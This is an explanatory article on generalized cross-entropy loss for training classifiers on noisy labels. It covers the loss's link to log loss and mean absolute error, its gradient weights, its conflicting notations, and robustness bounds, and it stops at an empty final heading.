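# Generalized cross-entropy loss and the choice of q when labels are noisy

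## Noisy labels and the two losses that GCE joins

Generalized cross-entropy (GCE) is a loss function for training a classifier when some of the training labels are wrong. Zhang and Sabuncu (2018) proposed it in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels* as a compromise between two older losses. Log loss, also called cross-entropy, is the usual choice for classification. Mean absolute error (MAE) is far less sensitive to wrong labels but trains slowly and sometimes badly. A single setting, q, determines where GCE falls between them. When q is close to 0, the model fits the labels closely, including the wrong ones, and when q is 1, the loss is MAE. The formula has since spread from image classification to language models, where the label is often the next word of an example text.

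### From scores to a loss

A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and computes a score for each class. The scores can be of any size and either sign. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities by raising e to each score and dividing by the total:

u_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Here z_i is the score of class i and u_i is its probability. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and horse become probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

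A loss is a number computed from the model's prediction and the example's label. It is small when the two agree and large when they do not. Training adjusts the model to lower the average loss over the dataset. Log loss, MAE and GCE all depend on the prediction only through the label probability p, which is the probability the model gives to the label in the dataset. If the photograph above is labelled "cat", p is 0.67. If a worker mislabelled it "dog", p is 0.24, and training pushes the model towards "dog", because the loss is calculated the same way whether or not the label is correct.

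### Where wrong labels come from

Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, list human mistakes, measurement errors and labellers' subjective biases as causes of label noise. They add that labels for large datasets often come from crowd workers or automatic web searches, both of which are unreliable.

The share of wrong labels depends a good deal on how the labels are collected. In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to relabel the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, with three workers labeling each image. A single worker's label was wrong 17% to 18% of the time, and all three workers agreed on only 60% of the images. Taking the majority vote halved the error to 9%. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred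 classes, one worker labeled each image and 40% of the labels were wrong. For data collected from the web, the paper lists estimates of 38% wrong labels in Clothing1M, a set of a million clothing images, and 20% in the food dataset Food-101N.

AI systems now do some of the labelling too, and they introduce their own errors. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) introduces TRIVIA+, a benchmark for detectors that flag false statements by language models. It includes clean labels and four sets of noisy ones. One noisy set comes from a commercial language model that judged whether each answer agreed with the source text, which is a common way to get cheap training labels. The other three simulate errors at a rate of 15%. Two of these imitate annotators who disagree with the final label, and the third flips labels at random.

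Human comparisons are another source of noisy labels. Reward models, which score another model's outputs, are trained on labels from people who pick the better of two outputs. Each label has only two possible values, so every error records the worse output as the better one.

The noise rate, written η, is the share of training labels that are wrong. Two datasets with the same η can still differ in which wrong labels appear. Under uniform noise, a wrong label is equally likely to be any of the other classes. With ten classes and η = 0.4, a photograph of a cat has a 60% chance of keeping its correct label and about a 4.4% chance of receiving each of the nine wrong ones, so "cat" is still by far the most common label on photographs of cats.

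Under class-dependent noise, the chance of an error and its direction depend on the true class. Zhang and Sabuncu simulated this on CIFAR-10 by relabelling trucks as automobiles, birds as airplanes and deer as horses, and by swapping cats and dogs, each with a fixed probability. At a 40% noise rate, a dog has a 40% chance of being labelled "cat" and no chance of being labelled "ship". The rate applies only within the affected classes, which are five of the ten equally large classes, so 40% class-dependent noise in this set-up means that 20% of all labels are wrong.

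Real annotators' errors fit neither pattern exactly. Wei and colleagues found that the errors in their CIFAR labels looked like a mixture of the two, with a low rate of scattered mistakes and frequent confusion between a few similar classes. Trucks and automobiles, for example, were mistaken for each other about 25% to 30% of the time. They also found that the errors depended on the individual picture as well as its class. Most of the theory about robust losses assumes that errors don't depend on the individual picture.

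### Log loss and mean absolute error

Log loss is −log p, where log is the natural logarithm. It is 0 when the model is certain of the label and grows without limit as p approaches 0.

MAE adds up the absolute differences between the predicted probabilities and the ideal ones, which are 1 for the label and 0 for every other class. The label's class contributes 1 − p. The other classes' probabilities sum to 1 − p, so they contribute the same amount, and the total is 2 − 2p. The factor of 2 only rescales the loss, and most later work drops it and writes 1 − p. In *Minimax Generalized Cross-Entropy*, Bondugula, Mazuelas and colleagues (2026) interpret 1 − p as the chance that a classifier would contradict the label if it drew its answer at random according to its own probabilities.

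Suppose a model has learnt from many good examples what cats look like, then meets a cat labelled "dog" and gives that label p = 0.001. The log loss on this example is 6.9, as much as about 65 well-fitted examples at p = 0.9 combined. Raising p from 0.001 to 0.01 would reduce the log loss by 2.3 but MAE by only 0.009. Training with log loss therefore pushes the model strongly to fit the examples it fits worst, and in a noisy dataset many of those have wrong labels. Under MAE, the loss on any one example is at most 1, so the total loss is often lowest when the model fits the majority and leaves a few odd labels unfitted.

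That arithmetic has a drawback, because a low p does not prove that a label is wrong. The picture may show an unusual breed of dog that the model has not learnt yet, and learning it lowers MAE just as little as fitting a wrong label would.

Ghosh and colleagues proved that MAE tolerates uniform noise, because its sum over all possible labels is the same for every prediction. They then tested it on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. With clean labels, log loss and MAE both reached about 99% accuracy. With 60% uniform noise, accuracy fell to 59% with log loss but stayed at 98% with MAE. Ghosh and colleagues warned that training with MAE would be slow, and on harder data it also reached lower accuracy. When Zhang and Sabuncu trained on CIFAR-100 with clean labels, MAE never exceeded 38.3% accuracy in 2,000 passes through the data, while log loss reached 39.9% after seven. MNIST is an easy dataset,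 so MAE's high accuracy there is little evidence of how well it works on anything larger.

### The GCE formula

GCE is

L_q(p) = (1 − p^q) / q, with 0 < q ≤ 1.

At q = 1 it is 1 − p, which is MAE without the factor of 2. At q = 0 the formula would divide zero by zero, so that end needs a limit. Write p^q as exp(q log p) and expand it:

p^q = 1 + q log p + (q log p)²/2 + …

Subtracting this from 1 and dividing by q gives

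L_q(p) = −log p − q(log p)²/2 − …

As q approaches 0, every term after the first vanishes, leaving log loss. Zhang and Sabuncu reach the same limit with L'Hôpital's rule. The leading correction to log loss grows with the square of log p, so it is negligible for labels to which the model assigns a probability near 1 and large for those to which it assigns a low probability.

The values of the loss show the same thing:

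| Label probability p | Log loss (q → 0) | GCE, q = 0.3 | GCE, q = 0.7 | 1 − p (q = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 1.66 | 1.14 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 2.50 | 1.37 | 0.99 |
| 0.001 | 6.91 | 2.91 | 1.42 | 1.00 |

The choice of q hardly affects the loss in the top row, but in the bottom row, where the label fits badly, it changes the loss by a factor of almost seven. For any q above 0, the loss cannot exceed 1/q, which is 1.43 at q = 0.7, the value that Zhang and Sabuncu used in most of their experiments. Training depends more on the slope of the loss than on its height, and GCE weights each example's log-loss gradient by p^q.

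### Where the loss came from

The formula is much older than its use on noisy labels. In 1964 the statisticians George Box and David Cox proposed (x^λ − 1)/λ as a transformation for data. Replacing x with p and λ with q, then reversing the sign, gives GCE. Physicists call the Box-Cox function the Tsallis logarithm, after Constantino Tsallis, who in 1988 proposed a generalized entropy for systems that ordinary statistical mechanics describes poorly. *Perspectives on Tsallis Statistics for Artificial Intelligence* (da Costa and Modenesi, 2026) surveys the machine learning work that builds on Tsallis's ideas, including robust losses.

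Ferrari and Yang (2010), in *Maximum Lq-likelihood estimation*, used the function to fit statistical models. The standard method, maximum likelihood, chooses the parameters that maximize the sum of the log probabilities of the data. Ferrari and Yang replaced the logarithm with the deformed logarithm, which they wrote L_q, and GCE took its other name, the L_q loss, from them. According to *Tilting maximum Lq-Likelihood estimation for extreme values drawing on block maxima* (2018), Hasegawa and Arita had introduced the method independently in 2009. Ferrari and Yang wanted better estimates from small samples, not a way to handle wrong labels, and they accepted a little bias in return for less variance. Their estimator weights each observation by a power of its probability under the model, as GCE does, but in one of their worked examples the gain came from giving *more* weight to improbable observations,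 whereas GCE is meant to give them less.

Work on label noise developed separately. Long and Servedio proved in 2010 that, for a large family of convex losses that includes the logistic loss, even a small amount of uniform noise can reduce a linear two-class classifier to random guessing. In *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise*, van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015) found a convex loss outside that family and proved it robust to uniform noise. This "unhinged" loss is 1 − v, where v is the classifier's raw score, taken as positive when it agrees with the label. Ghosh and colleagues then extended the theory of noise-tolerant losses to many classes and showed that MAE is noise-tolerant. A year later, Zhang and Sabuncu joined the two lines of work by using the Box-Cox formula to connect MAE with log loss.

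Zhang and Sabuncu are a little loose in treating MAE and the unhinged loss as the same up to a constant. The unhinged loss of van Rooyen and colleagues is linear in the raw score and has no lower bound. MAE is proportional to 1 − p, where p comes from passing the scores through softmax, and this flattens the loss at both ends. The unhinged loss is also convex in the scores while MAE is not, so convexity arguments for the unhinged loss do not carry over to GCE.

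### One loss, several notations

Researchers in different fields arrived at this loss separately and use conflicting symbols for it. Sypherd, Diaz and colleagues (2019), in *A Tunable Loss Function for Robust Classification*, study the α-loss, which began in privacy research as a model of an adversary guessing private attributes. The α-loss is (α/(α − 1))(1 − p^(1 − 1/α)), which equals GCE when α = 1/(1 − q). Bondugula and colleagues use β = 1/q.

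Papers that start from the Tsallis logarithm use an order equal to 1 − q, and many of them also call this order q. Examples are Ferrari and Yang, and Lin and Ie (2026), who apply the loss to the probability that a reasoning model reaches the correct answer in *How Fast Should a Model Commit to Supervision?*. *Two-temperature logistic regression based on the Tsallis divergence* (2017) uses t for the same order. In work on fine-tuning language models, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025) use Zhang and Sabuncu's formula with α in place of q in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, and they also try values far above 1. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) use the same α in *Gradients Must Earn Their Influence* and give the conversion to the Tsallis order.

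| Notation | Conversion from GCE's q | Log loss at | MAE at | q = 0.7 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCE (Zhang and Sabuncu) | q | q → 0 | q = 1 | 0.7 |
| α-loss (Sypherd and colleagues) | α = 1/(1 − q) | α = 1 | α = ∞ | 3.33 |
| Minimax GCE (Bondugula and colleagues) | β = 1/q | β → ∞ | β = 1 | 1.43 |
| Tsallis order (Ferrari and Yang; Lin and Ie) | 1 − q | 1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Fine-tuning (Li and colleagues; Wang and colleagues) | α = q | α → 0 | α = 1 | 0.7 |

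Two of these clashes can lead someone to use the wrong loss. The first involves α. In a fine-tuning paper, α = 0.7 gives a fairly robust loss, but in the α-loss of Sypherd and colleagues it corresponds to q = −0.43, which puts even more weight on improbable labels than log loss does. The second involves q. Lin and Ie report good results under label noise at q = 0.75, but their 0.75 is a GCE exponent of 0.25, so someone who copied 0.75 into a GCE implementation would be running a much more MAE-like loss than they did.

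It is also easy to confuse the order of the loss with the order of its entropy. da Costa and Modenesi associate robustness to outliers with a Tsallis index above 1, yet every robust loss in the table has a Tsallis order below 1. Wang and colleagues show that the lowest expected loss any prediction can achieve under GCE is a Tsallis entropy of order 1 + q. The loss itself has order 1 − q, so the two orders always add up to 2. At q = 0.7, the loss has order 0.3 and the entropy has order 1.7. The safest way to copy a setting from this literature is to look up which value the paper assigns to log loss and convert from there.

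## How q changes the pull of each example

Training changes a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its scores, in many small steps. At each step, the training program takes a batch of examples and computes each example's gradient, the direction of parameter change that would raise its loss fastest. The program then moves the parameters in the direction opposite to the average gradient. An example with a long gradient strongly affects the model, while one with a gradient near zero has almost no effect, however large its loss is. The setting q works by changing the lengths of these gradients.

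### The gradient in the parameters

GCE depends on the parameters only through p, so by the chain rule its gradient is the slope of the loss in p times the gradient of p. The derivative of p^q is q p^(q−1), and dividing by q cancels the q in front, so the slope is

dL_q/dp = −p^(q−1)

Write ∇ for the gradient with respect to the parameters. Then

∇L_q = −p^(q−1) ∇p = p^q × (−(1/p) ∇p)

The expression in brackets is the gradient of −log p. The gradient of GCE is therefore the log-loss gradient multiplied by p^q. At q = 0.7, an example with p = 0.9 keeps 93% of its log-loss gradient, one with p = 0.5 keeps 62% and one with p = 0.01 keeps 4%. Zhang and Sabuncu describe this as reweighting the examples without a separate procedure for finding the weights, because the weights come from the model's own probabilities at every step.

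Since p^q is a single positive number, q changes the length of an example's gradient but never its direction. A cat labelled "dog" pulls the model towards "dog" at every q, though the strength of the pull varies. Some other robust losses do reverse the pull. Pellegrino, Szczecina and Fieguth (2025), in *Hard Samples, Bad Labels*, test one called Blurry Loss, −p^γ log p, which reverses it when p is below e^(−1/γ). With γ = 0.7, this loss pushes the model away from any label with p under 0.24.

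### The gradient in the scores

The factor p^q gives the size of the GCE gradient relative to the log-loss gradient, which itself varies with p. To find the absolute strength of the pull, we apply the chain rule once more, from p to the scores that softmax turns into probabilities.

Let z_y be the score of the given label and S the sum of exp(z_j) over all classes, so that p = exp(z_y)/S. By the quotient rule,

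∂p/∂z_y = exp(z_y)/S − (exp(z_y)/S)² = p(1 − p)

Raising the score of another class j lowers p, and the same rule gives ∂p/∂z_j = −p u_j, where u_j is the probability of class j. Multiplying both by the slope of the loss, −p^(q−1), gives

∂L_q/∂z_y = −p^q (1 − p)

∂L_q/∂z_j = p^q u_j

The example's weight is p^q(1 − p), the size of the first line. The probabilities of the other classes sum to 1 − p, so a training step raises the label's score by as much as it lowers the other scores combined.

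The photograph from the previous section has probabilities of 0.67 for cat, 0.24 for dog and 0.09 for horse. If its label is "dog", log loss pushes the dog score up with a strength of 0.76, the cat score down with 0.67 and the horse score down with 0.09. At q = 0.7, these strengths fall to 0.28, 0.25 and 0.03. Under MAE, they fall to 0.18, 0.16 and 0.02.

How far the parameters move also depends on how the network computes its scores, which q does not affect. Ou and Zhang (2023) use this fact in *A Curriculum View of Robust Loss Functions* to compare many losses. They show that all losses that depend only on p pull a given example in the same direction and differ only in their weights. Li and colleagues derive the same weight for predicting the next word of a text.

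### Where the weight is largest

The weight is zero at p = 1, because there is nothing left to learn from that example. For any q above 0 it is also zero at p = 0. The peak lies in between, where the derivative of the weight is zero:

d/dp [p^q − p^(q+1)] = p^(q−1) [q − (q + 1)p] = 0

The weight is largest at p = q/(1 + q), which is 0.23 for q = 0.3, 0.41 for q = 0.7, and 0.5 for MAE. Log loss has weight 1 − p, which is largest at p = 0. Within the original range of q, the peak never exceeds 0.5, so GCE does not give the most weight to examples that the model already gets right with confidence.

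The peak also gets lower as q rises. The largest possible weight is 1 for log loss, 0.32 at q = 0.7 and 0.25 under MAE. Training at high q is therefore slow partly because the steps are smaller, and a higher learning rate can offset this. But the learning rate scales every step equally, so raising it doesn't change the ratio between two examples' weights, which determines how much wrong labels matter relative to correct ones.

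### A wrong label against a nearly learned one

Suppose a partly trained model is given two examples. One is probably mislabelled, and the model assigns its given label a probability of p = 0.01. The other has a correct label that the model has nearly learned, with p = 0.9.

| | Log loss | GCE, q = 0.3 | GCE, q = 0.7 | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight at p = 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.249 | 0.039 | 0.0099 |
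| Weight at p = 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.097 | 0.093 | 0.09 |
| First weight divided by second | 9.9 | 2.6 | 0.42 | 0.11 |
| Loss at p = 0.01 | 4.61 | 2.50 | 1.37 | 0.99 |

The weight of the nearly learned example stays between 0.09 and 0.10 as q changes, while the weight of the suspect example falls by a factor of 100 from log loss to MAE. The suspect example therefore goes from pulling about ten times as hard as the nearly learned one to about a ninth as hard. The two weights are equal at a q of about 0.51, but that value is specific to this pair of probabilities and is no guide to choosing q. A low q such as 0.3 can greatly weaken the pull of a wrong label and still leave it stronger than that of a correct one.

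The effect is larger over a whole dataset. With 100 examples, 60 correctly labeled at p = 0.9 and 40 wrongly labeled at p = 0.01, the weights under log loss add up to 6 for the correct labels and about 40 for the wrong ones. At q = 0.7, the totals are 5.6 and 1.6. The comparison is rough because the pulls from wrong labels scattered over many classes partly cancel out, while those from correct labels tend to reinforce each other.

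### Why a bounded loss matters

The bottom row of the table gives the most that training could gain by fitting the wrong label completely. The net gain is usually smaller, because changing the model to call this cat a dog also makes it less sure about similar cats with correct labels.

Suppose that each similar cat would fall from p = 0.9 to p = 0.5. Under log loss, that adds 0.59 per cat, so fitting the wrong label lowers the total loss even if it damages seven correct examples. At q = 0.7, it lowers the total only if it damages at most three, and under MAE at most two. Because log loss is unbounded, the possible reduction from fitting a wrong label keeps growing as the model gives that label a lower probability. At p = 0.0001, the log loss on the wrong label would be 9.2, enough to outweigh damage to 15 correct examples. The limit would still be three at q = 0.7 and two under MAE, because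 those losses are bounded and were already close to their maximum.

A loss can evidently do well on noisy labels without being bounded, provided its weights favour the right examples. Log loss has no upper limit, but its weight in the scores never exceeds 1. The problem is that this weight stays near 1 when p is tiny. MAE is close to its maximum at p = 0.01 but has almost no pull there. From this mismatch between the size of a loss and its pull, Wang, Hua and colleagues (2019) conclude in *IMAE for Noise-Robust Learning* that theorems about the size of the loss are not enough to explain robustness. Their loss, IMAE, grows without limit as p approaches 0 but gives each example a weight of exp(Tp(1 − p)). With T = 8, an example at p = 0.5 gets about seven times the weight of one near p = 0. On CIFAR-10 with 40% uniform noise, a network trained with IMAE reached 81.5% test accuracy, compared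 with 66.9% for MAE and 63.3% for log loss.

### MAE does not treat all examples equally

Zhang and Sabuncu (2018) compare the slopes of log loss and MAE in p and write that "MAE treats every sample equally", a statement later work often repeats. It is correct in the sense that the slope of MAE, written here as 1 − p, is −1 everywhere, while the slope of log loss is −1/p, which is steep at low p.

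Training cannot change p directly, however. It changes p through the scores, and softmax is nearly flat when p is close to 0 or 1, so the same small change in a score moves p much less there than in the middle. In the scores, MAE's weight is p(1 − p). It is 0.0099 at p = 0.01, 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.09 at p = 0.9, so the example in the middle pulls 25 times as hard as the first. Wang, Hua and colleagues made this correction and attributed MAE's robustness to its emphasis on examples about which the model is uncertain. (They write MAE as 2 − 2p and add up the pushes on all the scores, so the weight appears in their paper as 4p(1 − p).)

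MAE does not give every example the same pull, and a correct label with a low p has almost none. This matters when a model trained with MAE performs badly. In the CIFAR-10 experiment described above, the network trained with log loss fitted 75% of the wrong training labels and 96% of the correct ones. With MAE it fitted only 8% of the wrong labels, but also only 74% of the correct ones.

It is less clear why MAE undertrains. Wang, Hua and colleagues attribute it to the small spread of MAE's weights, which gives informative examples too little advantage over the rest. They found that multiplying all the weights by a constant did not help, as one would expect if the ratios between weights matter rather than their absolute size. They also argue that a small spread makes correct and wrong labels hard to distinguish, but Ou and Zhang object that MAE undertrains even when every label is correct.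 Ou and Zhang attribute the problem more to the small gradients at the start of training, when p is low for nearly every example. Their explanation fits the clean-label results better.

### A low p has two meanings

A wrong label and a correct label that the model has not yet learned can have the same predicted probability p. GCE then gives them the same weight, so raising q to reduce the weight of the wrong label reduces the weight of the correct one by the same factor.

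In practice, hard images with correct labels overlap heavily in loss with mislabelled ones. *Alleviating Noisy-label Effects in Image Classification via Probability Transition Matrix* (2021) reports a classification loss of about 1.5 for both kinds on CIFAR-10 and about 1.7 for both on ISIC 2019, a collection of skin-lesion photographs. Under log loss, those values correspond to a p of about 0.2, where q = 0.7 cuts an example's pull to about a third of what log loss would give it. In the skin-lesion data, some of the examples it weakens would be unusual but correctly diagnosed lesions.

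Forouzesh and Thiran (2023), in *Differences Between Hard and Noisy-labeled Samples*, studied the problem with datasets in which they controlled both difficulty and noise. They made some classes harder by giving them fewer examples, making their examples more varied, or altering the images so that they lay closer to the boundary between classes. Separately, they replaced some labels at random. Loss and the model's confidence responded the same way to difficulty and noise. They found only one measure that rose with noise but not with difficulty, which was the distance between an example's internal representation in the network and the average representation of its labelled class, taken halfway through training. That distance contains information that p lacks, so no choice of q can recover that information.

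A test by Pellegrino and colleagues suggests that giving low-p examples less weight can do harm when most labels are correct. They trained networks with different losses and used the predictions on held-out images to search for wrong labels. They scored each search by F1, which combines the share of wrong labels found with the share of flagged labels that really were wrong. On CIFAR-100 with 40% uniform noise, GCE at q = 0.7 scored 0.80 and log loss 0.71. With 10% noise, log loss did better, scoring 0.50 against 0.49 on CIFAR-100 and 0.82 against 0.74 on the clothing pictures of Fashion-MNIST. When fewer labels are wrong, more of the low-p examples are merely hard, and a loss that gives little weight to those examples leaves them looking like errors. The results fit this explanation, but the experiment does not isolate that cause.

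### How correct and wrong labels separate during training

At the start of training, the parameters are random, so p is unrelated to whether a label is right. With ten classes, p is around 0.1 for both correct and wrong labels, and GCE gives them similar weights. Something other than the weighting has to separate the two groups before the weighting can help.

Correctly labelled examples reinforce one another. Photographs of cats labelled "cat" share visible features, so their pulls add up, and learning from some of them raises p on the others, including hard ones. Under uniform noise, the wrong labels on cats are spread across nine other classes, so they have no common pattern to reinforce. As the model learns what cats look like, p falls on cats with wrong labels.

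Under log loss, the advantage does not last. In *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020) trained a network on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels flipped at random. The network first predicted the true class even for many of the mislabelled images, but later memorised their wrong labels. They also proved that the same happens in a linear classifier with two classes. As the model learns the correct labels, their weight 1 − p shrinks and the weight of the wrong labels grows, until the wrong labels dominate the gradient.

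The 2018 paper gives early evidence that GCE changes this course. Zhang and Sabuncu trained on CIFAR-10 with 40% uniform noise and plotted the average p for correct and wrong labels separately. Under log loss, the average for wrong labels stayed low at first, then climbed quickly as the model began to overfit. At q = 0.7 it remained much lower. This is expected from the weight p^q(1 − p), since a wrong label whose p has fallen has little pull to raise it again. The evidence covers only artificial noise of the easiest kind, and an average doesn't show how many hard but correct examples were also stuck at a low p.

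Ou and Zhang later measured the weights themselves. For each loss they divided the average weight of correct labels over the whole of training by that of wrong labels, so a ratio below 1 means that a typical wrong label pulled harder than a typical correct one. These are their results on CIFAR-10, where the human labels are a noisy set collected by Wei and colleagues:

| Kind of noise | Log loss | GCE, q = 0.4 | MAE |
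|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, three noise rates | 0.39 to 0.77 | 0.89 to 1.04 | 3.22 to 3.56 |
| Class-dependent | 0.32 | 0.36 | 1.00 |
| Human labels, 40% wrong | 0.53 | 0.72 | 1.32 |

At q = 0.4, GCE only brought the two groups roughly level under uniform noise. It had less effect with human labels and almost none under class-dependent noise, where the wrong labels share a pattern that the model can learn. Test accuracy followed the same order. Compared with training on clean labels, training on the human labels lowered it by 28.5 percentage points under log loss, 21.9 under GCE and 10.4 under MAE. Ou and Zhang chose q = 0.4 to illustrate a range of weight curves, not to get the best accuracy, so the middle column does not necessarily show the best that GCE can do.

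Even a high q leaves wrong labels with some pull, and over a long enough run that can be enough for the model to fit them. In the example with 60 correct and 40 wrong labels, once the correct ones reach p = 0.999, their weights add up to only 0.06. If the wrong labels are still at p = 0.01, their weights total 1.6 at q = 0.7 and 0.4 under MAE, so they outweigh the correct labels under both losses. At q = 0.7, p on the wrong labels would have to fall to about 0.0001 for the totals to be equal. Once p on a wrong label starts to rise, GCE also speeds up the fitting for a while, because the weight at q = 0.7 grows eightfold between p = 0.01 and its peak at p = 0.41.

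Ou and Zhang observed this result on MNIST, where a network trained with MAE at a constant learning rate eventually overfitted the wrong labels. Hu and Ma (2026), in *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning*, saw a similar pattern with GCE on CIFAR-100. Test accuracy rose quickly at first, then levelled off or fell under several of the five noise settings they tried. They attribute this to gradual overfitting of the wrong labels.

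## What is proved about robustness, and what is not

The weight p^q(1 − p) describes a single step of training. Theorems about robust losses concern the model with the lowest average loss, assuming training could find it. The clean risk R(f) of a model f is its average loss over all the pictures it might be given, each with its correct label. The noisy risk R^η(f) is the same average after a random process has changed a share η of the labels. Training on noisy data can lower only an estimate of the noisy risk, so the aim is to prove that the model with the lowest noisy risk also has a low clean risk.

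### Symmetric losses under uniform noise

The central theorem comes from Ghosh and colleagues. Call a loss L symmetric if adding it up over all c possible labels gives the same constant C for every prediction. Under uniform noise, each wrong label has probability η/(c − 1). The noisy risk is therefore

R^η(f) = (1 − η) R(f) + (η/(c − 1)) × (average total loss over the wrong labels)

By symmetry, the total over the wrong labels is C minus the loss on the true label, which averages C − R(f). Substituting this and collecting terms gives

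R^η(f) = (1 − ηc/(c − 1)) R(f) + ηC/(c − 1)

The last term is the same for every model. The factor in front of R(f) is positive whenever η is below (c − 1)/c, so models have the same order under the noisy risk as under the clean risk, and the same model minimizes both. With ten classes the limit is 90%. At that rate the correct label is no more common than any single wrong one, and the labels carry no information. At η = 0.4 the factor is 0.56, so noise shrinks the differences in risk between models to a little over half their original size.

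MAE meets the condition. Written as 1 − p, its sum over all c labels is always c − 1, because the probabilities sum to 1. The proof assumes nothing about the data or the kind of model, because the equation holds for each model separately, whether it is a linear classifier or a deep network.

### GCE is not symmetric

For GCE, the sum over all labels is (c − Σ u_i^q)/q, where u_i is the probability of class i. When q is below 1, this depends on the prediction. Zhang and Sabuncu showed that it always lies between two values:

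(c − c^(1−q))/q ≤ sum over labels ≤ (c − 1)/q

The sum of the loss over all possible labels is lowest when the model spreads its probability evenly over the classes and highest when it is certain of one class. With ten classes, the sum ranges from 11.4 to 12.9 at q = 0.7, and from 20.6 to 90 at q = 0.1. For log loss, its minimum is 23 and it has no upper limit.

Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026), in *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks*, give a result that helps explain what this variation does. They prove that any loss splits uniquely, up to constants, into a symmetric part and a label-independent part, which is the average of the loss over all classes. By the same calculation as above, uniform noise multiplies the symmetric part by 1 − ηc/(c − 1) and leaves the label-independent part unchanged. For GCE, the label-independent part is lowest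 when the prediction gives every class equal probability. At 40% noise with ten classes, its weight relative to the symmetric part rises by a factor of 1.8, so noise makes the best model less confident.

Lemire Paquin and colleagues subtract the part of GCE that breaks symmetry. The resulting loss, SGCE, is symmetric at every q. Like GCE, it becomes MAE at q = 1, but as q goes to 0 it approaches a multi-class version of the unhinged loss instead of log loss.

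### How large the damage can be

Since the sum over labels varies only within known limits, GCE comes with a weaker guarantee than MAE. Zhang and Sabuncu derive it in three steps. They start from the noisy risk, this time keeping the sum as it is:

R^η(f) = (1 − ηc/(c − 1)) R(f) + (η/(c − 1)) × (average sum over all labels)

They then replace the sum by its upper and lower limits, which confines the noisy risk of any model to a band of width η(c^(1−q) − 1)/(q(c − 1)). Finally, they compare the model with the lowest noisy risk to the model with the lowest clean risk. The first has a noisy risk no higher than the second, so its clean risk can be worse only by as much as the width of the band allows. Dividing that width by the factor in front of R(f) gives

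excess clean risk ≤ η(c^(1−q) − 1) / (q(c − 1 − ηc))

At q = 1 the right-hand side is zero, which recovers the theorem for MAE. For ten classes and 40% uniform noise, the values are:

| q | Limit on excess clean risk | Largest possible loss | Loss when every class gets 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.6 | 10 | 2.06 |
| 0.3 | 1.07 | 3.33 | 1.66 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 2 | 1.37 |
| 0.7 | 0.11 | 1.43 | 1.14 |
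| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.90 |

At q = 0.7, the guarantee limits the error rate if the classes are perfectly distinguishable, so that the lowest possible clean risk is zero. Bondugula and colleagues prove that 1 − p, where p is the probability given to the true class, is never larger than the GCE loss. A clean risk of 0.11 therefore means that a classifier that samples its answers from its own probabilities would be wrong at most 11% of the time. If it always gives its top class instead, each error requires p to be at most 0.5 and so has a loss of at least 0.55, which caps the error rate at 21%. At q = 0.1, the bound of 5.6 is useless in the same situation, because even a model that has learned nothing and gives every class a probability of 10% has a clean risk well below it.

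The guarantee also weakens quickly as the noise rate increases. At 80% noise, the limit for q = 0.7 is 1.14, up from 0.11, which is about the loss of a model that gives every class equal probability.

The bound gets tighter as the number of classes grows. With a hundred classes and 40% noise, the limit at q = 0.7 is only 0.03. This does not make CIFAR-100 an easier problem than CIFAR-10, because the theorem describes the best model and does not cover whether training finds it. MAE has a perfect guarantee on both datasets, yet it trained poorly on CIFAR-100 even with clean labels.

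### Class-dependent noise and the assumption of zero clean risk

When the chance of an error depends on the true class, symmetry alone does not guarantee robustness. Let η_i be the chance that a label of class i is wrong and η_ij the chance that it becomes class j. Ghosh and colleagues prove that MAE still has the same minimiser on clean and noisy data if the best model has a clean risk of zero and each η_ij is smaller than 1 − η_i, so that the correct label remains more common than any single wrong one.

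In the proof, the noisy risk equals a constant minus a weighted sum of the losses on the wrong classes. For a picture of true class y, the weight on class i is 1 − η_y − η_yi, which is positive by the first condition. The noisy risk is therefore lowest when the loss on every wrong class is at its maximum. A model with zero clean risk achieves this, because it gives every wrong class a probability of zero. If no such model exists, raising the loss on one wrong class may require lowering it on another, and the unequal weights can change which model has the lowest risk.

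Zero clean risk requires p = 1 on the true label of every picture, which rules out any picture that could reasonably belong to two classes. Suppose blurred photographs of a certain kind show a cat 60% of the time and a dog 40% of the time. If the noise turns 30% of "cat" labels into "dog" and leaves "dog" labels alone, the observed labels are 42% cat and 58% dog. The first condition holds, since 0.3 is less than 0.7, but the best answer under MAE changes from cat to dog. Feng, Zhi and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction*, point out that much earlier theory excluded such inputs by assuming that every input has one certain class. Ghosh and colleagues call the zero-risk condition "restrictive", though they add that symmetric losses did well in their experiments without it.

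They also prove a result that allows the noise rate to vary from picture to picture, provided that the wrong labels are spread evenly over the other classes. With ten classes and a noise rate of at most 40%, the model with the lowest noisy risk has a clean risk of at most 1.8ρ, where ρ is the lowest possible clean risk. This result applies to MAE and other symmetric losses, but not to GCE with q below 1.

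For GCE, Zhang and Sabuncu give a class-dependent theorem under the same two conditions. It bounds the difference in *noisy* risk between the clean and noisy minimisers by

((c^(1−q) − 1)/q) × (average of 1 − η_y)

In the paper's CIFAR-10 set-up, where half the classes have 40% label noise, the bound is 1.14 at q = 0.7. Oddly, the bound grows as the noise falls. With no noise it is 1.42, although the two minimisers are then the same model and the true difference is zero. Every GCE loss at q = 0.7 lies between 0 and 1.43, so the noisy risks of any two models can differ by at most 1.43 even without the theorem. The theorem becomes informative only when q is close to 1, so it offers little support for using q = 0.7 against systematic errors.

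### What GCE learns when labels are random

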